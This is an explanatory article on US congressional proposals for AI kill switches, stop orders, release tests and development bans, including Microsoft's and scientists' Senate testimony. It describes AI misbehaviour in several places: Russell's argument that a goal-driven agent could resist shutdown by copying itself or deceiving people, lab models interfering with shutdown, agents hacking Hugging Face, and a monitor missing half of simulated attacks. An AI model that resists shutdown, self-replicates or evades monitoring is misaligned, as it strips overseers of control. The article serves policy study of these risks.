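# Proposals in the United States Congress for Safety Brakes on AI

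## What a safety brake on AI is and how Congress could require one

A safety brake on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a built-in mechanism that people can use to slow, restrict or stop the system when it behaves dangerously. The strongest kind is a kill switch, or shutdown capability, which can stop a model from running and cut off its users. Since 2023, company executives, scientists and legislators have asked the United States Congress to require such brakes on the most powerful systems. Some proposals would require companies to keep a kill switch ready. Others would let the government order a shutdown, hold a system back until it passes a test, or forbid companies to build certain systems.

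None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and no federal statute requires a general shutdown capability for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that kill switch bills were still in committee that month and that members were already planning for the Congress that convenes in January. Some existing federal powers do apply to AI. In June 2026, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, but restricting access does not require the developer to have a working way to turn the model off.

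### How a frontier model works

Bills usually define frontier models by the cost or computing power required to train them. To train a model, developers start with a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers. They run text and other data through it on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. Further rounds of training make the model better at following instructions, writing code and carrying out long tasks. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

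Running a trained model to produce answers or actions is called inference. The developer, or a cloud company working with it, loads copies of the model's weights onto servers in data centers. A person types a request into an app, or another company's software sends one through a programming interface, and the servers return the model's output. Many customers now use models as agents. Software passes the model's output to tools that run commands or open web pages, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats the cycle, sometimes for hours with nobody watching each step.

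Under this arrangement, users never hold the weights. Every request passes through machines that the developer or its cloud provider controls, which makes a brake practical. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and cannot recall or switch off other people's copies.

### Where a brake can act

The bluntest brake stops inference on the servers, so every user loses the service at once. This is more complicated than the phrase "kill switch" suggests, because the strongest systems run across many computers and no single switch turns them off, as Axios (2026) explained in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Operators can also throttle a model, which means slowing or limiting its use without stopping it.

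A brake on access is narrower because the developer suspends only one account, or everyone whose use fits a suspicious pattern, and leaves the model running for the rest. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, already sells a product of this type for AI agents. According to Axios, it lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs to keep working.

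An even narrower brake disables a single capability. For example, a developer might stop a model from executing code while letting it continue to answer questions. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House of Representatives bill, lists this option alongside throttling, full shutdown and a move to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A backup matters because abruptly stopping a model can cause harm if a hospital or a power company depends on it.

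Brakes can also be built into computing hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid authorization. In principle, such chips could stop a stolen copy of a model, or one whose operator refuses to cooperate, which no control in the developer's own software can do. The think tank acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need stronger protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all cutting-edge chips included the mechanism.

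The remaining points come earlier in a model's life. A developer can delay release until testing is complete, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its dangers and flaws. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer can no longer prevent its general use. A developer or a government can also stop development itself, by halting a training run or preventing one from starting. Only a brake this early addresses the risks of a model that is finished but unreleased, because the company's own staff and software may be using it on the company's machines, and cutting off outside customers would not stop that use.

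Wherever a brake acts, someone first has to notice that something is wrong. Under OpenAI's procedure, as Axios described it in September 2026, an AI monitor reads the written reasoning of the company's agents and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic, another leading developer, tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitor missed half of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight of them every time. Anthropic designed these attacks specially for the test, so the results don't show how often the monitor would miss ordinary misbehavior. They do mean that even a perfect off switch could go unused while harm was being done, because no one had noticed it.

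Many of the proposals stem from worry about loss of control, a situation in which an AI system pursues goals its developer or operator did not intend and they cannot readily stop it. The bills define the term differently, some much more broadly than this.

### Four kinds of brake

Congress can turn these technical options into law in four main ways, and a single bill may combine several of them.

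The mildest requirement is a **shutdown duty**, which obliges a developer to be able to stop its system, much as building codes oblige an owner to install sprinklers. It does not specify when the developer must stop the system. A company that sees trouble may still hesitate, because shutting down would lose it revenue and leave its customers without service.

A **stop order** moves that decision to the government. An official determines that something dangerous has happened and orders the company to restrict or shut down its system. Several bills would make this an emergency order that takes effect immediately, before any appeal is decided. A stop order is of little use without a shutdown duty, since a company cannot obey an order that its engineers have no means of carrying out. The AI Kill Switch Act therefore contains both. The German broadcaster DW observed in July 2026 that the government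 would still be relying on the cooperation of private, profit-driven companies. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who want kill switches have not made clear who would use them, what exactly would shut off, and when doing so would be justified.

Under a **release test**, a developer must submit its model for evaluation and may not deploy it until it has met the law's conditions. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing program of this kind in the Department of Energy. Testing before release is especially useful for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them later. However, a test catches only the dangers that evaluators look for and that the model displays during the evaluation.

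A **development ban** forbids companies from building certain systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed one for superintelligence, roughly, AI that far surpasses human abilities. A ban doesn't require anyone to spot misbehavior in time or a shutdown switch to work, but it does require a definition of the forbidden system that a court can apply before the system exists, and some way to find out who is training what. It also gives up any good the system would have done, which the other three kinds of brake try to keep.

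How widely each bill applies depends on its definitions. A *covered entity* is a company to which the bill applies, *covered technology* is the kind of system it regulates, and a *covered incident* is the kind of event that triggers a report or an order. Each bill defines these terms separately, so two bills that would both require a "kill switch" can apply to quite different companies, and a bill may fail to cover a dangerous event of the very kind it was written to address.

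### From testimony to law

Only a law binds anyone, and many of the best-known proposals for AI brakes have never been bills at all.

Some proposals began as testimony, in which invited witnesses speak briefly to a congressional committee, submit a longer written statement and answer members' questions. Testimony can spread an idea, but it has no legal force, and a committee can advance a bill without a hearing. A framework is a plan or set of principles, usually from a member of Congress or a company, without the legal text needed to carry it out. For example, Senator Mark Kelly's 2025 "AI for America" plan raised the possibility of requiring government agencies to red-team AI products before release, but Roll Call reported in *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* that Kelly had not introduced legislation to go with it.

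A discussion draft has legal text, and lawmakers circulate it to collect objections before they commit themselves. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated one in June 2026 that would have displaced state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). They then reworked it into the FRONTIER Act and introduced that as a bill. Only a member of Congress can formally introduce a bill. The bill then receives a number, such as H.R. 9917 for the AI Kill Switch Act, and goes to the committee responsible for its subject.

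Most of the obstacles lie beyond that point. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, sets out the usual route:

1. **Committee.** The chair decides which bills get attention, and committees never formally consider many of those they receive. If the chair takes a bill up, members vote on amendments and then, by majority, on whether to send it to the full chamber.
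2. **House of Representatives.** The majority party's leaders largely control which bills reach a vote. Most go through a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and requires two-thirds of those voting. Otherwise the House usually sets special terms for the debate, and a simple majority is enough.
3. **Senate.** Final passage also takes a simple majority, but senators can prolong debate indefinitely to prevent the vote, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending debate takes three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 of its 100 members.
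4. **Agreement between the chambers.** Both must pass the same text, word for word.
5. **The president.** He has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, and Congress rarely manages it.

In 2026 the last step looked as hard as any. President Donald Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation with regulation. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and will then chair the committees and schedule the votes. But a brake bill will still need 60 Senate votes in most circumstances, and either Trump's acceptance or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

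A bill also lapses if it has not completed every step by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027. In 2010, Senator Bingaman's office told constituents that even bills approved in committee are "considered dead" unless a member reintroduces them in the new Congress, where they start over.

The time left to pass a bill in this Congress is the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the seating of the new Congress. Congress has held one after every election since 2000. It passed 49 regular spending acts in lame-duck sessions up to 2024, as well as major bills such as the annual defense authorization, according to *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, wants his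 bill passed in the current lame-duck session, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The bill was still in committee at the end of November, which left him about five weeks.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

States can also pass AI laws, and a federal law on AI brakes could displace them, which is called preemption. Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by saying so in a statute. *Federal Preemption* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) explains that Congress can also preempt them by implication, when the structure and purpose of a federal law show that Congress meant to displace state rules.

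Congress can preempt some state laws and leave others in force. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. ChangeLab Solutions, a nonprofit that works on health law and policy, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which displaces state pollution standards weaker than the federal one but leaves stricter ones in place. A federal ceiling forbids states to go further. If Congress required developers to be able to shut down a model within a day, a floor would still let California require shutdown within an hour. A ceiling would prevent that, so developers would have one standard to meet across the country.

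A statute can set a ceiling on state regulation without using the word "ceiling". A later edition of *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023) notes that the Supreme Court has found state laws preempted because they conflicted with Congress's goal of setting a regulatory ceiling. A brake bill that doesn't specify whether it sets a ceiling therefore leaves part of that question to judges. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in several areas. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling.

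## Microsoft's 2023 proposal and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On September 12, 2023, Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), he asked Congress to require safety brakes on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids, traffic networks and emergency services.

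The subcommittee's chair, Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, had released their own framework for AI legislation a few days earlier. They also called for "safety brakes" but meant something quite different by the term.

### The argument from elevators

Smith began with older machines. As cities grew taller, people feared that an elevator's cables would snap. Elisha Otis developed a brake that would catch the car before it fell, and city building codes soon required such brakes on all elevators. (Smith also credited Otis with inventing the elevator, but hoists are much older. Otis's contribution was the brake.)

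Governments have since done the same with other technologies. They require circuit breakers in buildings because a power surge can start a fire. School buses must have an emergency brake in case the main brakes fail, and drivers must learn how to use it. Aircraft must carry collision avoidance systems, and pilots must be able to act on the warnings.

Smith concluded from these cases that where a failure could cause serious or widespread harm, the law should often require suppliers to install a backup safety system, and should also ensure that people know how to use it. His plan therefore gives duties to both developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, the organizations that use them.

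### Smith's plan on a power grid

The plan has four components, and Smith said the details needed more thought. To see how the components would fit together, suppose a regional grid operator uses AI to balance electricity supply and demand. The AI reads sensors across the network, sends commands to power plants to raise or lower output, and opens and closes switches to reroute power. Staff watch from a control room but do not approve each command.

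**Defining the high-risk class.** Congress would direct regulators to decide which systems need brakes. Smith suggested that they start with highly capable AI systems that:

- take decisions or actions affecting large-scale networks;
- process or direct physical inputs and outputs;
- operate at least semi-autonomously; and
- would pose a significant risk of large-scale harm if they failed.

The grid system meets all four criteria because it runs a large network, controls physical switches, acts without waiting for approval and could cause a blackout. A chatbot that answers questions about customers' bills would not qualify. A tool that only advises the control room is harder to classify. It takes no action itself, but busy staff may follow its advice every time. Smith left such cases to the regulators.

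The developer would have to design a brake into the system. Smith expected the type of brake to vary, but each would need to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate the AI if it behaved in an unintended way. On the grid, the developer might add separate software that checks each command against the safe load of every power line. If a command would overload a line, the software would block it, alert the control room and disconnect the AI. A backup, which Smith's outline doesn't require, would then have to take over immediately, because supply and demand on a grid must match from moment to moment.

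The grid operator, as the deployer, would have to monitor the system and test it periodically. It would also have to prove that it could operate the brake and that the AI remained under human control at all times. It might hold drills on a simulated grid, in which trainers feed the AI false sensor readings and staff have to spot the bad commands, disconnect the AI and balance the grid themselves.

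**Licensing the data center.** The AI could run only in data centers whose operators held a license. To get one, an operator would have to build in another way to intervene in case the brake in the AI system failed. If an intruder disabled the developer's brake, for example, data center staff could still shut down the servers. But they would see computing loads and network traffic, not overloaded power lines, so someone in the control room would probably have to tell them something was wrong.

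This last requirement could also have brought Microsoft business, because it is one of the largest cloud computing providers. A grid operator with its own servers would have had to get a license for them or rent computing power from a company that had one.

Smith's plan for infrastructure is mainly a shutdown duty. He did not propose giving officials the power to order a shutdown, and he did not specify when a grid operator would have to use its safety brake.

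### The other meaning of "safety brakes"

Senator Blumenthal's office published the senators' framework as a one-page outline. It lists "safety brakes" under the heading of protecting consumers and children. Companies that deploy AI in high-risk or consequential situations would have to tell people when AI is making decisions, particularly adverse ones, and people would have a right to human review.

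If a bank's AI rejected a mortgage application, the framework would require the bank to tell the applicant that AI made the decision, and the applicant could ask a person to reconsider it. The AI would continue deciding other applications during the review. The reviewer might correct one mistake without finding out whether the AI had made the same mistake in many other cases.

Smith's brake would let the deployer's staff stop the whole system, whereas the senators' version would let a customer challenge one result. Neither is a good substitute for the other. A right to review would do little on the power grid, because a blackout would happen long before anyone could review the command that caused it. Shutting down a bank's lending system would be a disproportionate remedy for one unfair refusal.

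The senators gave notice and human review as examples of safety brakes. Their wording allows for a shutdown mechanism but does not mention one. Smith nevertheless praised the framework for recognizing the critical role of safety brakes, then immediately discussed power grids and traffic. The shared phrase made the two proposals sound more alike than they were, because human review can protect people from unfair decisions but is not a safety brake in the usual sense.

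### The licensing plan

The framework's licensing provisions, separate from its provision on safety brakes, offered a way to hold back dangerous systems. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To qualify for a license, they would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, but the senators did not specify whether it could suspend a license or order a company to take a model offline.

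Smith supported licensing for the most capable models. He wrote that the risks were too important, and their scale too hard to know, to leave to companies' self-regulation alone. At the hearing, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), he compared a new model to a new Boeing airliner, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before an airline can fly it. He also expected existing agencies to keep their roles. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, would need to learn how to assess AI in medicine.

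Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a law would define the models that needed a license. Smith replied that the few largest models were relatively easy to regulate. He worried more about a cheap open-source model that did only a few things well, if one of them was helping someone create a dangerous virus. A rule based on size or cost would not cover that model, and a rule broad enough to cover it might burden academics and small companies whose work posed little danger. Smith called this one of the hard questions and did not claim to have solved it.

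### Objections from Nvidia and a law professor

William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, wanted the rules to depend on how people use a model. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that an AI system for choosing a medical procedure might need a license, but one that controls a building's temperature would not. He doubted that any government could control the creation of models, because even a very large model fits on a USB drive and developers who could not train one in the United States would train it somewhere else. He said that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development.

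This is a serious objection to licensing frontier models, but it applies less to Smith's plan for infrastructure. A grid operator in Ohio can't move its power lines abroad, so Congress could require any AI system it uses to have a brake, wherever the developer trained the model.

Dally proposed keeping a human in the loop, so that a person stands between the AI's output and any action that could cause grievous harm. He said this would prevent AI from taking over and shutting down the power grid. He dismissed uncontrollable artificial general intelligence as science fiction, and Blumenthal replied that science fiction has a way of coming true.

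Requiring a person's approval is safer than a brake in one respect, since nothing happens until the person agrees, but it loses much of the speed that makes AI useful. Smith later gave the example of Microsoft using AI to intercept cyberattacks on Ukraine faster than a human could detect them (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). Requiring a person to approve every response would have removed that advantage. Companies will want to let AI act alone in cases like this, where a brake matters most.

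Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought Congress risked asking for too little. He warned against "half measures", meaning steps that are necessary but leave companies' financial incentives untouched. His examples included audits, assessments and certifications, which companies can turn into box-checking exercises. Hartzog did not discuss power grids at the hearing, but his warning applies to Smith's plan, because a grid operator that designs its own drills could pass them every year without being ready for a real emergency.

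Hartzog wanted liability for harm, rules on how companies design AI, and bans on some uses, including emotion recognition and predictive policing. He said that when lawmakers go straight to guardrails, they fail to ask whether a system should exist. For the power grid, that would mean asking whether AI should control the switches or only advise the people who do. Smith told the subcommittee that Hartzog was right to reject half measures, but Smith's plan assumes that companies will hand control to AI.

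### How far the elevator analogy holds

In Otis's brake, the pull of the hoisting rope held a spring in place. If the rope broke, the spring snapped outward and caught in notched rails beside the car, so the failure itself set off the brake. A circuit breaker, which is almost as simple, trips when the current passes a fixed limit. In both cases, engineers knew which failure they were guarding against and had a physical sign of it.

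An AI brake must first recognize the failure. If the grid system cuts power to a neighborhood, it may be preventing a wider blackout or making a mistake, and the command to the switch looks the same either way. Smith required the brake to detect "unintended behavior", which is the hardest part of its job. Developers can't list every bad behavior in advance because, as Smith acknowledged elsewhere in his testimony, the most capable models are hard to predict, and people often discover the limits of their abilities only by using them.

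Smith and Hawley discussed an incident from February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Smith said that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system, that Microsoft had not envisioned such a use, and that it fixed the problem the next day. Hawley objected that the fix came after the fact. A next-day fix may be soon enough for a chatbot, but a failure in an AI system controlling a power grid would have to be stopped much sooner.

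The comparisons with buses and aircraft are somewhat better, because both involve a trained person who can use judgment. But a bus driver can feel the main brakes failing, while control room staff may get no such warning from an AI system. Automated monitors are far from reliable substitutes, as Anthropic's test of its own monitor showed.

Smith's analogy partly holds because he focuses on infrastructure. Engineers know which voltages and line loads are safe, so a brake can monitor the grid without interpreting the AI's behavior. They have no comparable measurements for a general-purpose model that writes software and answers medical questions. Even on a grid, such a brake would miss some dangerous decisions, such as cutting off a hospital while keeping every power line within its safe limits.

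False alarms also do more harm than they do with a household circuit breaker. A household breaker that trips for no reason leaves a kitchen dark for a few minutes, but needlessly disconnecting the grid's AI on a hot afternoon could cause the blackout that the brake was supposed to prevent. The developer therefore can't make the brake safe just by making it more sensitive.

The timing also differed, because cities required elevator brakes after Otis had shown that his worked, while Smith wanted Congress to act before most of the AI systems in question existed. He conceded that relatively few AI systems then had enough control over infrastructure to need a brake. But he argued that Congress should not delay, because AI was advancing rapidly and lawmakers should begin writing rules for a future they knew was coming.

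That is a reasonable argument for starting early, because it is easier to design a brake into a new system than to add one after a grid operator has come to depend on it. If Congress acts early, it may describe the wrong systems. Smith's plan reduces that risk by letting regulators define the high-risk class, since they could revise the definition without a new statute.

### What became of the two proposals

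When Smith testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, neither his opening remarks nor his prepared statement mentioned safety brakes or licenses for AI models. He asked instead for faster federal permits for data centers and the electricity they need. He also wanted the country to train half a million new electricians over the next decade, teach AI skills more widely and spend more on basic research. He supported security rules for exports but opposed caps on the number of AI chips companies could ship to many friendly countries.

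Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, asked how harmful it would be to require government approval of AI in advance, as he said Europe did. Smith answered that "we have to be very careful not to have these preapproval requirements", including in the states, because they would slow innovation. In 2023, Smith had told Blumenthal that companies should need a government license before releasing the most advanced models, just as people need one to drive.

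Smith still supported some federal oversight. When Cruz asked whether he would support a ten-year pause on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some form of federal preemption, Smith said yes. He wanted the federal government to lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews", but did not say whether those reviews should give it the power to block a release.

In his written answers to senators' questions after the hearing, Smith favored voluntary standards and "risk-based guardrails". He told Senator Maria Cantwell that even the industry had few agreed ways to identify the most likely AI risks and test for them reliably. This is also an obstacle to safety brakes, because a regulator needs an agreed test to decide whether a brake is good enough. He wrote to Senator Edward Markey that Microsoft makes sure a person can review and override critical decisions about eligibility or access to services.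 This is close to what Blumenthal and Hawley had meant by safety brakes, but Smith was describing the company's own practice, which Microsoft could change without asking Congress.

Blumenthal had hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but none came, and the framework itself appears never to have become a bill. He and Hawley later included one part of it, testing before release, in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

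## Scientists' calls to the Senate for off switches and recalls

On July 25, 2023, seven weeks before Brad Smith testified about power grids to the same subcommittee, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley questioned three witnesses who worried that people might lose control of AI. They were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor whose research helped create modern AI; and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Only Russell proposed a kill switch and named the behavior that should trigger it.

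### Why an AI system might avoid shutdown

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell asks how people can "maintain power, forever, over entities" that will eventually become more powerful than people. He calls this the problem of control.

Developers have traditionally built AI by giving a machine an objective and letting it work out how to achieve it. If they specify the objective badly, a capable machine will pursue the wrong thing very effectively. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king whose wish turned his food to gold. His example was social media, where companies trained algorithms to maximize clicks. He argued that the algorithms learned to manipulate people into becoming more predictable users. His evidence came from theory and simulations, because the platforms had not given researchers the access needed to test the claim.

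Nobody directly chooses a language model's objective. Developers train the models to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, sell or win someone's love. Russell thought a model might absorb such goals, and that a conversation could then activate one. He interpreted the Bing chatbot's declarations of love to a married journalist this way.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to win as many customers as possible. The agent can't win any more customers once someone turns it off. If it can plan, it could work this out and would then have a reason to keep itself running, perhaps by copying itself to another machine or hiding what it was doing. It would not need a survival instinct, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. Russell told the senators that more intelligent systems could act to preempt human interference, acquire resources and deceive people about their intentions.

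Some prominent researchers doubt this. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, they wrote, but engineers don't have to build one into a machine. This is a good answer to people who assume that intelligent machines will want power, but a weaker one to Russell, because the agent in the example needs no goal beyond winning customers.

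A better reply is that engineers can give a system other goals that outweigh any reason to resist, such as obeying a command to stop. Russell's own research explores a version of this idea. If a machine is uncertain what people want, their decision to turn it off is evidence that it was about to do something wrong, so it has a reason to let them. But he told the senators that this technology was far too immature for Congress to require.

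Other skeptics doubted that language models were capable enough for any of this to matter. Russell partly agreed, saying that the models of 2023 could not deliberate for long and had trouble devising complex plans. That objection is much weaker now that companies run models as agents for hours at a time. In laboratory tests, some recent models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though researchers disagree about what this implies for ordinary use.

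### Russell's kill switch

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Russell asked in his opening remarks for "a kill switch that must be activated" if a system breaks into other computers or replicates itself. In his written testimony, he called this a "termination obligation", which he took from guidelines the Center for AI and Digital Policy developed in 2018.

Russell's proposal would require the provider of an AI system to include a "demonstrably effective" way to shut down the system, along with any copies or other active programs it had created. The provider would also have to use this mechanism when it detected certain conditions, such as self-replication. Smith's plan for infrastructure, by contrast, let the operator decide when to shut a system down.

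Russell's two triggers make sense because both could put a system beyond the reach of its off switch. A company can turn off its own servers, but a copy on someone else's computer would keep running. This is presumably why Russell extended the duty to copies. That part of the duty is also the hardest to meet, because no company can show in advance that its switch will work on machines it does not control. In practice, the company would have to detect the system's attempt to copy itself and stop it before a copy escaped, and Russell did not explain how.

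A statute would also need tighter wording that limits the triggers to unauthorized break-ins and copying. Security firms break into their clients' computers with permission to find weaknesses, and may use AI to do it. Operators also routinely run many copies of one model. Without that limit, the law would require companies to shut down systems that were working as intended.

Russell wanted a new federal agency for AI, but he did not say who would inspect the switches. He also did not propose a separate penalty for a company that failed to use one.

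### Recalls

Russell also proposed a second, much broader remedy, telling the senators that systems that break the rules "must be recalled from the market", whether they had defamed a real person or helped terrorists build biological weapons. He added in writing that the government might fine the provider. He also suggested a rule against revealing secret or proprietary information from a model's training data.

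A recalled system would stay off the market until the company could demonstrate that it would never repeat the behavior. Russell acknowledged that this could put a company out of business. By his figures, investors were putting about $10 billion a month into startups pursuing human-level AI, far more than any government agency could spend on making it safe. He saw the threat of a recall as useful because it would push companies to spend some of that money on understanding their own systems.

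He conceded that nobody knew how to write a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, so he chose specific behaviors instead. A ban on plainly unacceptable conduct would be a minimum, and a system that complied with it could still be dangerous.

Taken literally, the rule would have removed the leading chatbots from sale. ChatGPT had already invented a sexual harassment case against a law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor, and no developer could promise that its model would never make similar false claims. Russell expected companies to object that prevention was too hard, but he told the senators, "This is no excuse." He joked that even sandwiches had far more regulations than AI. Makers of aircraft and medicines must show that their products meet safety criteria before selling them.

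He was right to put the burden on the companies, but one penalty for every violation is too crude. A false sentence about a mayor calls for a correction and perhaps damages, whereas instructions for making a pathogen could justify taking a model offline that day. A workable recall law would have to distinguish between such violations.

Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said that consumers often ignore recalls, so an AI recall would need "a cop on the beat" to enforce it. Ignored recalls are less of a problem when a company runs the model on its own servers, because it can withdraw the model from everyone at once. The government would still have to learn of the failure, and Blumenthal pointed out that AI companies had no duty to report one. All three witnesses supported such a duty, and Russell said that reporting had to come before any involuntary recall.

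### What Amodei and Bengio asked for

Blumenthal compared Russell's termination duty to what Microsoft was already calling "safety brakes" and asked whether Congress should require them. Amodei said the idea made a lot of sense, but his first choice was to require new models to pass rigorous safety tests, including some by outside parties and government national security experts, before the public could use them.

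He wanted a brake as well because he did not fully trust the tests. The science was in its infancy, he said, and eventually a model would pass and then prove dangerous. "We also need a mechanism for recalling things," he told Blumenthal, or for modifying them. He did not specify what would trigger a recall, who would order it or what penalty a company would face.

Amodei was much more definite about the danger. Anthropic had spent six months studying biological weapons with outside experts and found that existing models could supply, incompletely and unreliably, some of the knowledge that would-be attackers can't get from textbooks. He saw a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all of that knowledge within two or three years, and urged Congress to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026.

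Bengio proposed licenses for the people and organizations that handle powerful systems. License holders would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm, and would have to allow independent audits. Regulators would restrict systems that posed an unacceptable risk. He did not ask for a kill switch at the hearing. Because no regulation would be perfect, he wanted governments to fund research on defenses against "rogue AIs" in secure laboratories across several allied countries. He said good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but he didn't explain how he calculated this.

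Amodei and Bengio worried about open-weight models because developers cannot recall them. Amodei thought the open models released by then posed fairly limited risks, but he expected later ones to be much more dangerous. Bengio suggested that governments immediately stop companies from releasing more of the largest models with open weights. Russell tried to find a brake that would still work after release.

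### The Senate's AI Insight Forum

He presented it on December 6, 2023, at a forum on "doomsday scenarios" that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hosted with one other Democrat and two Republicans. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, lists Bengio and Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among the participants.

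Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, proposed that developers prove before release that their systems would not cross certain "red lines" by replicating themselves, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. Any system that did so would be immediately terminated and removed from the market, and its provider might be fined.

Russell wanted every copy of an open-weight model to register itself and contain termination code that a regulator could activate. In July he had proposed making the provider responsible for using the off switch, but this proposal would give the government its own switch.

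Termination code seems unlikely to work on its own. The same statement calls it "trivially easy" to remove the safety training from open models, and someone who can do that could probably also delete the termination code or run the weights in software that ignores it. The regulator would then have control only over law-abiding users, not the people most likely to cause harm.

In his July testimony, Russell suggested changing the computers themselves as a possible solution. Ordinary computers run any program unless they recognize it as malicious. He proposed machines that would run nothing "unless it's known to be safe". At first, the hardware might check for a digital signature from an authorized software producer. Eventually, each program would carry a mathematical proof of its safety, which would remove the need for a potentially restrictive licensing authority. Governments could impose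 the rule through the few companies that can make the most advanced chips. Russell admitted that the change would be a huge undertaking for governments, industry and users.

Malo Bourgon, another participant, called for the power to stop a dangerous system before anyone finished building it. He heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) said that the AI systems of the time posed no existential threat. But he expected developers to lose control of a system smarter than people, because they don't understand how their models work.

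As an interim measure, he suggested that companies test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had recently announced. If the results revealed a national security emergency, Congress could let the institute stop development. He did not define such an emergency or propose a penalty for defying an order to stop.

Bourgon's trigger also depends on companies being willing to find and report results that could halt their own work. He described their financial incentive to keep building as almost insurmountable. He raised the possibility of outside auditors, and in the longer term he wanted a new federal office that could license frontier development. He also proposed a registry of advanced chips and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe.

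### The warnings of 2026

By 2026, Bernie Sanders had become the Senate's most prominent advocate of stopping AI development. At a panel of American and Chinese scientists that spring, he said that the world's richest people were building "a runaway train with no brakes", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. He complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the danger. This overlooked the 2023 hearing and forum, though neither had produced a law.

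He had a new opportunity in September, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic because he believed neither company was taking the dangers seriously. In a widely shared post, Coxon suggested a pause in AI development as a possible solution. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) contrasted company insiders' warnings about human extinction with Congress's failure to act.

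Sanders cited Coxon's post in a letter inviting senators to a private, bipartisan briefing, as Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported. He had asked three people to speak:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI;
- Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and
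- Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face that summer.

*Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the program.

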